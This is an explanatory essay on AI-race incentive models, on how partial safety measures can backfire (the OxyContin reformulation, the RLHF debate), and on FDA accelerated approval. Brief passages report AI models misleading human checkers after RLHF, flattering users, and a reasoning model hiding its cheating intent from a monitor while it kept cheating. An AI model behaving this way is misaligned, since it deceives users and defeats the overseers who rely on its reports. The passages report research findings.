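When the race is short and the prize is much larger than any income along the way, two unsafe players split the prize sooner than two safe ones. Each earns *s* times as much per round but keeps it only with probability 1 − *x*, so safe development is better for the pair when *x* is above 1 − 1/*s*. A player choosing for itself has more reason to be unsafe. Unsafe play wins the whole prize instead of half against a safe opponent, and half instead of nothing against an unsafe one. If both kinds of opponent are equally likely, the expected payoff per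 round from unsafe play is 3*s*(1 − *x*) times that from safe play, so safe play is better for the player only when *x* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where the players would do better if all were safe but each has reason to be unsafe. Below 33%, unsafe development is better even for the group, and above 78%, players choose to be safe without regulation.

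In this short race, entry by a careful developer that is simply slower cannot lower the risk, however safe its system is, because the unsafe player always finishes first and *p* is zero. The careful company has to keep up by other means, such as better researchers, more computing power or safety methods that take little time. Speed matters less in a long race, where income along the way counts for more. At a setback risk of 60%, unsafe players dominate the short race, but safe ones take over in a very long one.

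### How one more competitor changes the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the speed-up as a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

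The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* considers a similar puzzle about governments. Investment theory normally advises waiting when a project is very uncertain, but waiting offers little protection if a rival's failure would ruin everyone. These incentives make even a careful developer's decision to join weaker evidence that the race is worthwhile, because a firm can have sound reasons to join a race that every firm, itself included, would be better off without.

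Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if a firm commits to slower, safer development, its competitors slow down too, provided they believe the commitment. A cautious project with public backing could have the same effect. In the break-even formula, *d* would then be negative, and entry could help even if the careful developer seldom led. Extra resources can also make AGI safer in a field with few firms, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its work on speed.

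*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a numerical model to estimate roughly how large the speed-up might be. The model covers a "takeoff period" from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on research into more capable systems. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake.

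| Number of competing labs | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan assumes that when all labs move at the same speed, the danger does not depend on how many labs there are, so the entire 22-point increase from two labs to three comes from the labs moving faster. This is far more than the four points that the invented example could absorb. However, Gan's labs are identical, so the comparison includes the added risk from another competitor without the benefit of that competitor being safer.

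Competition can make firms deploy too late as well as too early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of moving first can push firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk of going first. If everyone is waiting, a careful developer that goes first gives the others useful information about the danger. This argument applies to a limited, closely monitored release, but it is weak when the first failure could be catastrophic.

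The rival may be moving fast in response to the careful developer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, an American company that assumes China will race regardless overstates the risk of holding back. Their judgement about China's intentions could be wrong or go out of date, but the assumption that a rival will race regardless also needs evidence.

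### One lab's restraint and a common rule

Gan's main comparison sets three racing labs against the same three under a common rule. The racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the rule that maximises their joint expected profits, they put in 0.06% and take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6%. The slower path is safer because safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger at every later stage. Gan assumes the 18 months, adjusting the strength of competition until racing labs choose that pace, and then calculates the 69 months.

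The gap arises because a racing lab demands a larger safety gain in return for waiting. Gan measures the gain from a month's delay as the drop in cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger in each month. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers this total by 0.0025. A racing lab demands about 0.083, or 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the danger its haste creates and any delay reduces its chance of winning the prize. The prize has the larger effect in this calibration. If arriving early did nothing to help a lab win it, the risk would fall to 12% even without a common rule. If each lab instead bore the full danger of its own haste but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%.

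If one lab alone adopts the 0.06% limit, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, because each still gains by beating the other and either can still cause a catastrophe. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as when the limit binds all three. A much weaker rule that binds all three, and may delay arrival by at most 12 months, lowers the risk further, to 47%. Gan finds that rivals may even speed up in response to a small step back by one lab, which happens when the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps anyway.

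Restraint by one company still achieves 27% of the gain, or 18 percentage points, although this result is often used as a reason to dismiss it. In Gan's model, the lab that holds back makes the world considerably safer because its own system was as dangerous as the others and because the other labs hurry less without it. A careful developer can object that its system is safer than a rival's, but it then has to show that this difference and the market share it takes from the rival outweigh these effects.

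More safety work by every lab also lowers risk less than one might expect. Gan judges the audits in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 by a case in which every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%. The risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%. One reason is that Gan assumes diminishing returns, with five times the computing power producing only about 1.6 times as much safety learning. The other is that the labs cancel part of the gain by racing harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75%, the most that a 25% safety share allows. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4.1%.

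These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumes several other inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the gap shrinks from 69 points to 21. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, labs would not choose the racing speed Gan assumes, however strong the competition. The comparison between one lab's restraint and a shared limit is therefore more informative than any of the percentages.

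The labs in Gan's model also choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot respond to each other's moves. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. In one example, the leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows, and the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. Even this small loss is enough to make a profit-seeking firm race unless it expects its rival to slow down too.

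The two models also differ on the effect of safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms can advance faster without passing the safety threshold and so give up less by staying below it. In Gan's model, better safety makes haste less dangerous and encourages more of it. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on whether companies tie their speed to a safety standard or keep racing with better safeguards.

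In a second model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops cannot restart, and restraint depends heavily on what rivals can observe. When monitoring is very noisy, both firms may race until disaster is certain, because news that one has stopped arrives too late for the other to respond. When monitoring is precise enough, both eventually stop, although each would like to stop second. If each firm has too little confidence that the other is rational, they always race to disaster.

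Firms that can watch and respond to each other have a reason to be cautious first, because their rivals can reward it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where information increased the danger, teams choose a safety level once and cannot reward a rival's caution. A careful developer should therefore let outsiders verify when it slows down, but advertising how far ahead it is could increase the danger.

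### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online to play a version of this safe-or-unsafe game for real money, and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round. In each round, players earned one point each if both developed safely and two each if both developed unsafely. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The winner also received 100 points, worth £2, unless a setback took away everything that player had earned in the race.

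Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The 10% version differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation, which is small to moderate. The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the results of the other two.

A player who had just developed safely had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if the opponent had just done so. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimated effect was about half as large and just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction to an opponent may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

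The effect of falling behind was less certain and depended on what the players had just done. When both had just developed safely, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 30%. When a player had just developed unsafely and the opponent safely, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were further ahead were more likely to develop unsafely again. If companies react to their rivals as these players did, the safety advantage that justified entry can shrink during the race. Players were also more likely to develop safely after an opponent had done so, which gives some hope that companies would imitate a safer rival.

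### Have rivals copied safety practices?

Entry that fails the simple break-even test could still lower total risk if the rival imitates the careful developer. If the developer's example lowers the rival's risk by *c* points, entry helps while *d* is less than *p*(*r* − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. In the invented example, a three-point improvement at the rival raises the allowance for *d* from 4 points to 5.5. Imitation matters most when the developer rarely leads. If it leads one time in ten, displacing the rival adds only 0.8 points to the allowance, while the same three-point improvement adds 2.7. But if both systems run and their risks are independent, the rival's risk has to fall from 20% to about 9% before entry breaks even, which is lower than the careful developer's own risk.

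The best evidence of copying is about documents and public positions. Williams and Freund count 11 companies with frameworks like Anthropic's, so the format has spread. Fudenberg and Koh note that after Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to pace itself, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. This suggests that a leading company can change what its rivals are willing to say. It does not show that any of them delayed a model, spent more on safety or had fewer dangerous failures as a result. In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to adopt the common pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

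No published study appears to have measured whether one AI company's safety practice reduced the risk from another's systems. Such a study would need to show when each company adopted the practice, whether the practice worked, and whether companies were imitating each other or responding to something else, such as a new law or requests from large customers. If they were responding to something else, the careful developer deserves less credit, or none.

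Models of imitation can suggest which practices would spread. In Han and colleagues' game, players copy whoever earns more. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) varies which players compete with and learn from each other. When a few players had many more connections than the rest, unsafe development became much rarer under almost all conditions, while evenly connected networks made little difference. A prominent careful developer might therefore influence many others, but only if its caution is also profitable. Rivals are more likely to copy a cheap test that customers value than a delay of several months, even if the delay would reduce risk more.

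## How can a partial safety approach do more harm than none?

A rival that copies a safety practice reduces risk only if the practice itself does. A safeguard that works some of the time can still increase risk overall, because people behave differently around a system once it has a safeguard, and that change can do more harm than the safeguard prevents.

*The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956) explains how a partial fix can do harm. If an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for full efficiency, meeting more of the others may make matters worse. Suppose a monopoly owns the only factory in a town, overcharges its customers and pollutes the river. The high price keeps sales low, which limits the pollution. If a regulator breaks up the monopoly but does nothing about the river, people buy more and the river gets dirtier. The extra pollution can do more harm than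 the lower price does good.

The theory gives no reason to think that partial repairs usually fail. Anyone who claims that a safeguard does harm has to show how the fault it fixes was useful. With AI, the main possible benefits are that a visibly unsafe system keeps its users cautious, discourages wide use, keeps up the pressure for a better scheme, and gives people who want to misuse it no reason to look elsewhere.

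### False reassurance

People who believe a safeguard covers more than it does may take risks in the situations it doesn't cover. OxyContin, a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, is an example. Purdue Pharma introduced it in 1996 as a pill that released its dose over 12 hours. FDA officials at first believed that the slow release would make the drug less attractive to people who misuse painkillers, according to Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*. The original label wrongly stated that OxyContin had a lower potential for abuse, and Purdue built its marketing on that claim. But the slow release worked only while the pill was whole, and anyone who crushed it got 12 hours' worth of oxycodone at once.

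Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) report in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* that annual OxyContin sales grew from $44.8 million in 1996 to $1.5 billion in 2003. The label does not explain all of this growth, because medical societies were also urging doctors to prescribe more opioids for chronic pain. The reassurance was also partly dishonest, since Purdue pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading users about the risk of addiction. Even so, a real but incomplete safety feature helped to sell a dangerous drug to people who might otherwise have been more careful.

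Experiments have found evidence of something similar with AI. Many developers use human feedback to train models, which means that people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people to check a model's work before and after such training. The training made the model no better at the tasks, but it made wrong answers more convincing. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points in question answering and 18 in programming. The checkers had only a few minutes for each answer, so experts with more time might have done better, but many users check less carefully than these checkers did.

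People may take less care when they feel protected, but this does not usually cancel out a real protection. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that American seat-belt laws reduced traffic deaths. They found no significant evidence for economists' long-held suspicion that drivers who wear seat belts drive more recklessly. But a seat belt helps in most kinds of crash, so drivers are mostly right to trust it. The risk is greater when people are likely to rely on a protection in situations it doesn't cover. In the running example, a customer who hears that the careful developer's system has passed its safety tests, and then leaves it unsupervised for a week, is relying on protection that the safeguards don't provide.

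### Wider use

A method that makes a system better behaved also makes it easier to sell. Suppose people use a model a million times a day, and it causes two serious incidents per million uses, or two a day. A new training method halves the risk of each use but also makes the model so much more pleasant and dependable that use triples. Three million uses a day at one incident per million produce three incidents a day, 50% more than before.

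If a method removes a fraction *f* of the risk per use, total harm falls only if use grows by less than a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). That factor is two for a method that halves the risk and ten for one that removes 90% of it. Growth in use can therefore cancel out a modest safety improvement more easily than a large one.

AI researchers have argued for years about whether this happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of the training that Wen and colleagues tested. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to score well with the second. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF under Amodei at OpenAI from 2017, as a first step towards safety methods for more capable systems. Critics said that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer.

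In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended the research, arguing that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that companies would increasingly have adopted RLHF anyway, for their own reasons. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

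OpenAI had released ChatGPT shortly before, and much of the argument was about why it had succeeded. A commenter on Christiano's post thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had affected the field as much as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities would have. Christiano attributed its success to being an assistant that anyone could easily use, and to the public not having noticed how far the underlying models had improved. The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than their tone suggested. A respondent accepted that $10 billion might be 2–5% of a year's AI investment, broadly defined, and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had sped up progress by one to four weeks in total.

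Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which startled users with hostile replies in February 2023, then provided a possible test. The commenter cited a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". This is weak evidence because it depends on the guess. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports a more informative, controlled comparison. People preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They also preferred RLHF models to models of the same size that had learned only from examples, which counts somewhat against Christiano's view that imitation was nearly as good.

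Later experience also shows that an appealing model can be less safe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users in early trials had seemed to like the updated model.

RLHF almost certainly made AI more attractive to use. We don't know how much use it added, because ChatGPT's interface and price changed at the same time. Another comment cites an analyst's estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after launch, but that figure measures the success of the whole product rather than the effect of RLHF alone.

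More use of a model is harmful only if it adds to total use rather than replacing use of a rival's model. In the arithmetic above, suppose the extra two million uses had previously gone to a rival whose model also caused two incidents per million. The total would then fall from six incidents a day across both models to three from the improved model alone. A count of incidents also leaves out the benefits people get from most of the extra use. Some dangers hardly depend on the number of users, since a thief, for example, needs to steal a model only once.

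### Crowding out

A scheme that looks adequate can take money, staff and political attention away from a better one. Advocates of the better scheme then have a harder time getting people to listen, and the people who built the existing one now have a reason to defend it.

American opioid policy fits this pattern. Alpert and colleagues observe that governments focused on limiting opioid supply and gave less attention and funding to prevention and treatment. Crush-resistant pills were a popular way to do this. Evans and colleagues count 129 abuse-deterrent products in development by September 2014. The FDA encouraged companies to make them, five states required insurers to cover them, and 15 more considered doing so. Canada had a long dispute over whether to make such pills compulsory. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* (2025) points out that most opioid-related deaths in Canada did not involve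 people crushing, snorting or injecting pills meant for swallowing, so the measure could not have prevented them.

This shows which policies governments favoured, but not that treatment would have received more money without the new pills. Congress later provided $1 billion for prevention and treatment programmes under one law and $181 million a year under another, so the budget was not fixed. Crowding out is easier to establish when a law does it directly. If Mowshowitz read it correctly, the draft Anthropic bill he criticised would have replaced stronger state rules with weaker federal ones.

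Christiano's critics made a similar complaint about research, fearing that RLHF would hide a model's visible faults and that nobody would then look for the deeper ones. Christiano answered that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that they learn more about hard problems once they have dealt with the easy ones. Some critics also argued that the whole approach was impractical and that work on RLHF obscured this. Christiano disagreed, but he conceded that if they were right, it would be a powerful argument against RLHF, largely because most of its benefits would then not be real. The value of a partial scheme therefore depends heavily on whether it is the first stage of a complete one. Developers may learn how to detect unknown misuse by building safeguards against known misuse, but they may learn very little about a system that pursues goals of its own.

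### Shifted harm

Closing one route to harm can send people down another. According to the American Economic Association, drug-policy experts call this the "balloon" effect because pressing on a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. The best-studied case is Purdue's reformulation of OxyContin.

In April 2010 the FDA approved a new version of OxyContin that was hard to crush or dissolve, and in August Purdue stopped shipping the old one. As Purdue intended, misuse of the drug fell, by about 40% nationally between 2010 and 2014. But heroin deaths, which had been fairly stable for a decade, more than tripled over the same years.

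Timing alone could not show that the new pill caused the rise in heroin deaths, so Alpert and colleagues compared states. Before 2010, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been highest, and they did. Each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people by 2013. Before the change, heroin deaths had been almost unrelated to OxyContin misuse. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise. The result also held when the researchers left out Florida, where the authorities were closing clinics that sold opioids freely.

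The national heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by 21% without the new pill, which makes the pill responsible for as much as 80% of the increase. They got that figure by extrapolating to a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse. They detected no change in total overdose deaths, although the estimates were imprecise.

Evans and colleagues (2019) looked for the month in which each trend changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. They also sorted states by oxycodone use and by earlier heroin deaths, which they took as a sign of how easy heroin was to get. Heroin deaths grew fastest in states where both were high. Nationally, each opioid death that the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

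A safeguard can reduce the number of people doing something dangerous without reducing deaths if some of them switch to something more dangerous. By Evans and colleagues' rough figures, about 0.15% of people who misuse painkillers die of an opioid overdose in a year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. Suppose a new pill stops 1,000 people misusing painkillers, but 300 of them turn to heroin. The 1.5 painkiller deaths it prevents each year would be offset by 1.5 heroin deaths. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users that Alpert and colleagues cite, a third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had turned to heroin. The respondents were in treatment, and may switch more readily than other users.

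*The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) extended the same comparison to 2017 and found worse results. By then, dealers had begun mixing fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, into heroin and cocaine. A state with one standard deviation more OxyContin misuse before 2010 had 4.7 more overdose deaths of all kinds per 100,000 people in 2017. Powell and Pacula also found no fall in the number of people entering treatment for the first time, although Alpert had raised the possibility that the new pill would help in the long run because fewer people would start misusing a drug that was hard to crush.

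Other researchers dispute how much of this to blame on the new pill. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020) that an FDA panel could not separate the pill's effects from those of police action and the spread of illegal opioids. Pain News Network's *Did OxyContin's Reformulation Really Lead to More Heroin Use?* describes an analysis of national survey data that found no significant effect on heroin use among people who had misused OxyContin. Unlike death records, however, a household survey probably misses many of the heaviest heroin users.

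A more serious challenge comes from West Virginia. In *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments …*, Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) examined 9,419 opioid deaths there and found that most pills shipped to the state were not OxyContin. The shift from prescription to illegal opioids coincided more closely with the fall in total pill shipments, which began in the third quarter of 2011, than with the new pill's introduction a year earlier. They had no comparison state, so they could not establish a cause. They also cite Zhang and Guth, who concluded that most OxyContin users had moved to generic oxycodone.

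These findings cast doubt on the 80% figure but support the general mechanism, since in West Virginia too people seem to have turned to illegal drugs when pills became scarce. Graham, de New and colleagues (2023) report in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* that some OxyContin users first moved to a similar pill, Opana ER, and turned to heroin when its maker changed that pill too. They estimate that if Opana ER had stopped being an option in 2010, heroin deaths between 2009 and 2016 would have been up to a third lower. On this account, part of the harm came from changing OxyContin while leaving a very similar pill available.

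Harm can move between AI systems when one model refuses a request and the user takes it to another. It can also move within a single system. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often stated in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to leave them out, which removed the evidence a monitor needed, but much of the cheating continued.

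### How to recognise a harmful scheme

Misuse of OxyContin fell sharply, so the new pill would have looked like a success to anyone who measured only that. It is therefore a good sign when someone measures harm outside the system that the scheme protects. If the careful developer blocks a thousand dangerous requests, it matters whether the people who made them gave up or got an answer from the rival.

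A partial approach is also more likely to help when what it restricts has no easy substitute. Evans and colleagues found that combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did fall in states where oxycodone use had been high but heroin was scarce. By the same logic, a safeguard on an ability that only one model has should prevent more harm than one on an ability that any freely downloadable model has.

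An early improvement may not last. In *Abuse-deterrent formulations and opioid-related harms in North Carolina, 2010-2018*, DiPrete, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) compared 7,969 insured patients who started on abuse-deterrent opioids with similar patients on ordinary long-acting ones. In the first six weeks, the rate of opioid addiction diagnoses was 42% lower in the abuse-deterrent group, but after that the advantage disappeared. A developer that measures a safeguard only in the weeks after release could mistake a temporary benefit for a lasting one, particularly if people need time to find a way round the safeguard.

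It is a warning sign when use grows faster than risk per use falls and the new users are not switching from something worse. Another is when customers stop checking the system's work on tasks that the scheme does not cover. They have then misunderstood the scheme, even if its limits were documented.

Most of these signs appear only after release, but signs of crowding out can appear earlier, in a developer's budget and lobbying. The careful developer's partial scheme has begun to replace the complete one if the developer moves its researchers off the problem of unsupervised work once the misuse safeguards are ready, or tells legislators that those safeguards make a stricter rule unnecessary.

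## How does accelerated drug approval work, and how often has the early evidence held up?

A US drug company with an accelerated approval must complete its evidence, whereas an AI developer that finishes the first stage of a safety scheme can usually decide whether to build the rest. More than thirty years of accelerated approvals now show how often the early evidence was right.

### A rule that came out of the AIDS crisis

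Anthony Fauci led the US government's institute for infectious diseases through most of the AIDS epidemic. He recalls in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career* that patients could once get experimental drugs only through clinical trials, and that the FDA then took several years to approve a drug. Fauci thought this system had worked very well for other diseases but suited HIV badly, because patients were dying while they waited.

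*Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* describes how the protest group ACT UP confronted officials and won changes that shortened drug approval by two years or more. The FDA gave way to this pressure in stages. According to *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy*, in 1987 it set up ways for patients to get experimental drugs outside trials, and in 1988 it added a faster route to approval for conditions such as AIDS.

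The accelerated approval rule followed in December 1992. The FDA's explanation of the rule in the Federal Register (1992) discussed two HIV drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine, that the agency had already approved on a surrogate endpoint. Studies of the drugs' actual benefit were nearly complete at the time, and the makers had agreed in advance that the drugs would be withdrawn quickly if the benefit did not appear. The new rule made this arrangement a general procedure.

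One commenter on the proposal feared that it would fill the market with drugs that had some effect on the body but did not help patients. The FDA agreed that this would be bad, but did not expect the rule, with all its conditions, to bring "large numbers" of ineffective drugs to market. It also denied that it was lowering its standard. A drug's benefits still had to outweigh its risks, and only the kind of evidence for those benefits would change.

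### From application to conversion

Suppose a company has a drug for a lung cancer that has returned after chemotherapy. The disease is clearly serious, so the drug meets the first condition.

The second condition is that a drug must offer a "meaningful therapeutic benefit to patients over existing treatments" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Accelerated Approval of New Drugs for Serious or Life-Threatening Illnesses*, 2011). It might do this by producing a better response, or by helping patients who cannot tolerate the available drugs or do not respond to them. If the standard treatment shrinks tumours in 20% of patients, a new drug that also shrinks them in 20% would not normally qualify, even though it is much better than no treatment.

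Suppose the new drug shrinks tumours in 45% of patients. The FDA must judge whether this effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* distinguishes surrogate measurements that meet this standard from those "known to predict" a benefit, which can support regular approval. No formula separates the two, and in 1992 the FDA conceded that deciding whether a surrogate is good enough "is inevitably a matter of judgment".

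If the FDA approves the drug, it must set the terms of the confirmatory trial no later than the day of approval. The FDA's guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) lists possible terms, such as enrolment targets and a completion date. The company reports on the trial's progress about every 180 days, and the FDA publishes the reports. The drug's label must state that its benefit is uncertain. In the same guidance, the FDA advises against accelerated approval where an adequate confirmatory trial would be infeasible. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026), but the main duties come from legislation.

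The provisional period should end in conversion to regular approval or in withdrawal. The FDA may withdraw the drug if:

- the company does not pursue the trial with due diligence;
- the trial does not verify the benefit;
- other evidence shows that the drug is not safe or effective;
- the company promotes the drug with false or misleading material.

The law requires a comparison with existing treatment, but the evidence for that comparison is often weak. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined the early trials behind 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. The median trial had 143 patients, and 69% of the trials gave every patient the new drug. In those trials, the FDA had to compare the results with those of other studies, whose patients may have been healthier or sicker.

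### What the follow-up trials found

Accelerated approval soon became mainly a route for cancer drugs. *Recent Trends in Medicaid Spending and Use of Drugs* reports that 16 of the 40 approvals in the first decade were for HIV/AIDS. In 2020, 28 of 30 were for cancer.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined every accelerated approval for cancer from 2013 to 2023. They counted uses rather than drugs, because one drug can have separate approvals for several cancers. Of the 129 uses, 46 were approved in 2013–2017 and so had at least five years of follow-up. They classed a use as beneficial if a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

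The table combines their results with the breakdown of conversions in Hayes (2024), in *Study: Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty about cancer drugs' benefits*.

| Status by mid-2023 | Uses | Longer or better life | Neither shown | No result yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Withdrawn | 10 (22%) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Still pending, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 (15%) | 0 | 0 | 7 |
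| All | 46 | 20 (43%) | 19 (41%) | 7 (15%) |

The early evidence held up in about half of the 39 uses with a result. That rate is hard to reconcile with the FDA's expectation in 1992, although a trial that shows no benefit does not prove that a drug has none.

The FDA accepts a wider range of evidence than Liu and colleagues' test, so it converted nine uses that had not passed that test. It defines a clinical benefit as an effect that is "clinically meaningful in the context of a given disease", and it can accept another surrogate as proof. Between 2013 and 2023 it converted 48 cancer uses, only 19 of them (40%) based on overall survival, the time until a patient dies of any cause. It converted another 21 based on progression-free survival, which is how long patients live without their cancer getting worse, and seven based on tumour response, usually together with how long the response lasted.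 It converted the remaining one despite a negative confirmatory trial. A company can therefore gain early approval by showing that its drug shrinks tumours, and regular approval by showing that it delays their growth, without anyone learning whether patients live longer.

The FDA also seems to have loosened its requirements for converting drugs to regular approval for a time. Hayes reports that none of the 28 conversions from 2013 to 2020 relied on response rates, compared with seven of 19 from 2021 to 2023. Cliff points out in *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a release from the American Association for Cancer Research, that the FDA loses much of its leverage once it converts a drug. The agency then finds it harder to get further trials finished on time or to remove the drug.

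Conversion to regular approval may also leave the original doubt about a drug unresolved. Of the 48 converted uses, 30 changed on conversion. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* explains that the regular approval most often covered patients at an earlier stage of treatment. A good result in those patients is valuable, but it leaves some doubt about whether the drug helps the sicker patients for whom the FDA first approved it.

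Within the 2013–2017 group, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, and the time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

Later studies found similar results. Tibau and colleagues traced 166 cancer uses approved between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024 the FDA had converted 61% to regular approval, 18% were off the market and 20% were pending. Only a third of the converted uses had shown longer survival. Those uses had converted after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 for the other converted uses, so a long wait for confirmation is a mild warning that a drug may not extend survival. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020 and found longer survival in 25 of the 51 that the FDA had converted.

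Early evidence can also understate a drug's benefit. Tibau and colleagues rated trials on a European scale of how much a treatment helps patients. For uses that were converted to regular approval, 12% of the early trials showed a high benefit, compared with 47% of the confirmatory trials.

### What patients gained by not waiting

The HIV drugs are the pathway's clearest success. *A framework for assessing the impact of accelerated approval* (Gould, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) reports that all 30 HIV treatments that received accelerated approval met their follow-up requirements. The surrogates predicted patients' outcomes so well that the FDA came to accept them for regular approval. Most of the paper's authors worked in the drug industry, but few people dispute this part of the record. With these drugs and later improvements in their use, people with HIV can now expect to live almost as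 long as people without it.

Some cancer drugs have also justified their early approval. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites imatinib, which transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia, and pembrolizumab, which helps the immune system attack tumours. Merck, which sells pembrolizumab as Keytruda, says the pathway brought it to patients about three years sooner.

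Two groups have tried to add up such gains. Benedict and colleagues used a model to estimate a gain of 263,000 years of life (range 148,000 to 368,000) among about 911,000 US cancer patients by 2022. Naci and colleagues criticise this industry-sponsored study for leaving out 47% of the eligible uses and relying partly on non-randomised trials. For Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, they estimated a gain of 76,164 years of life among 178,708 patients.

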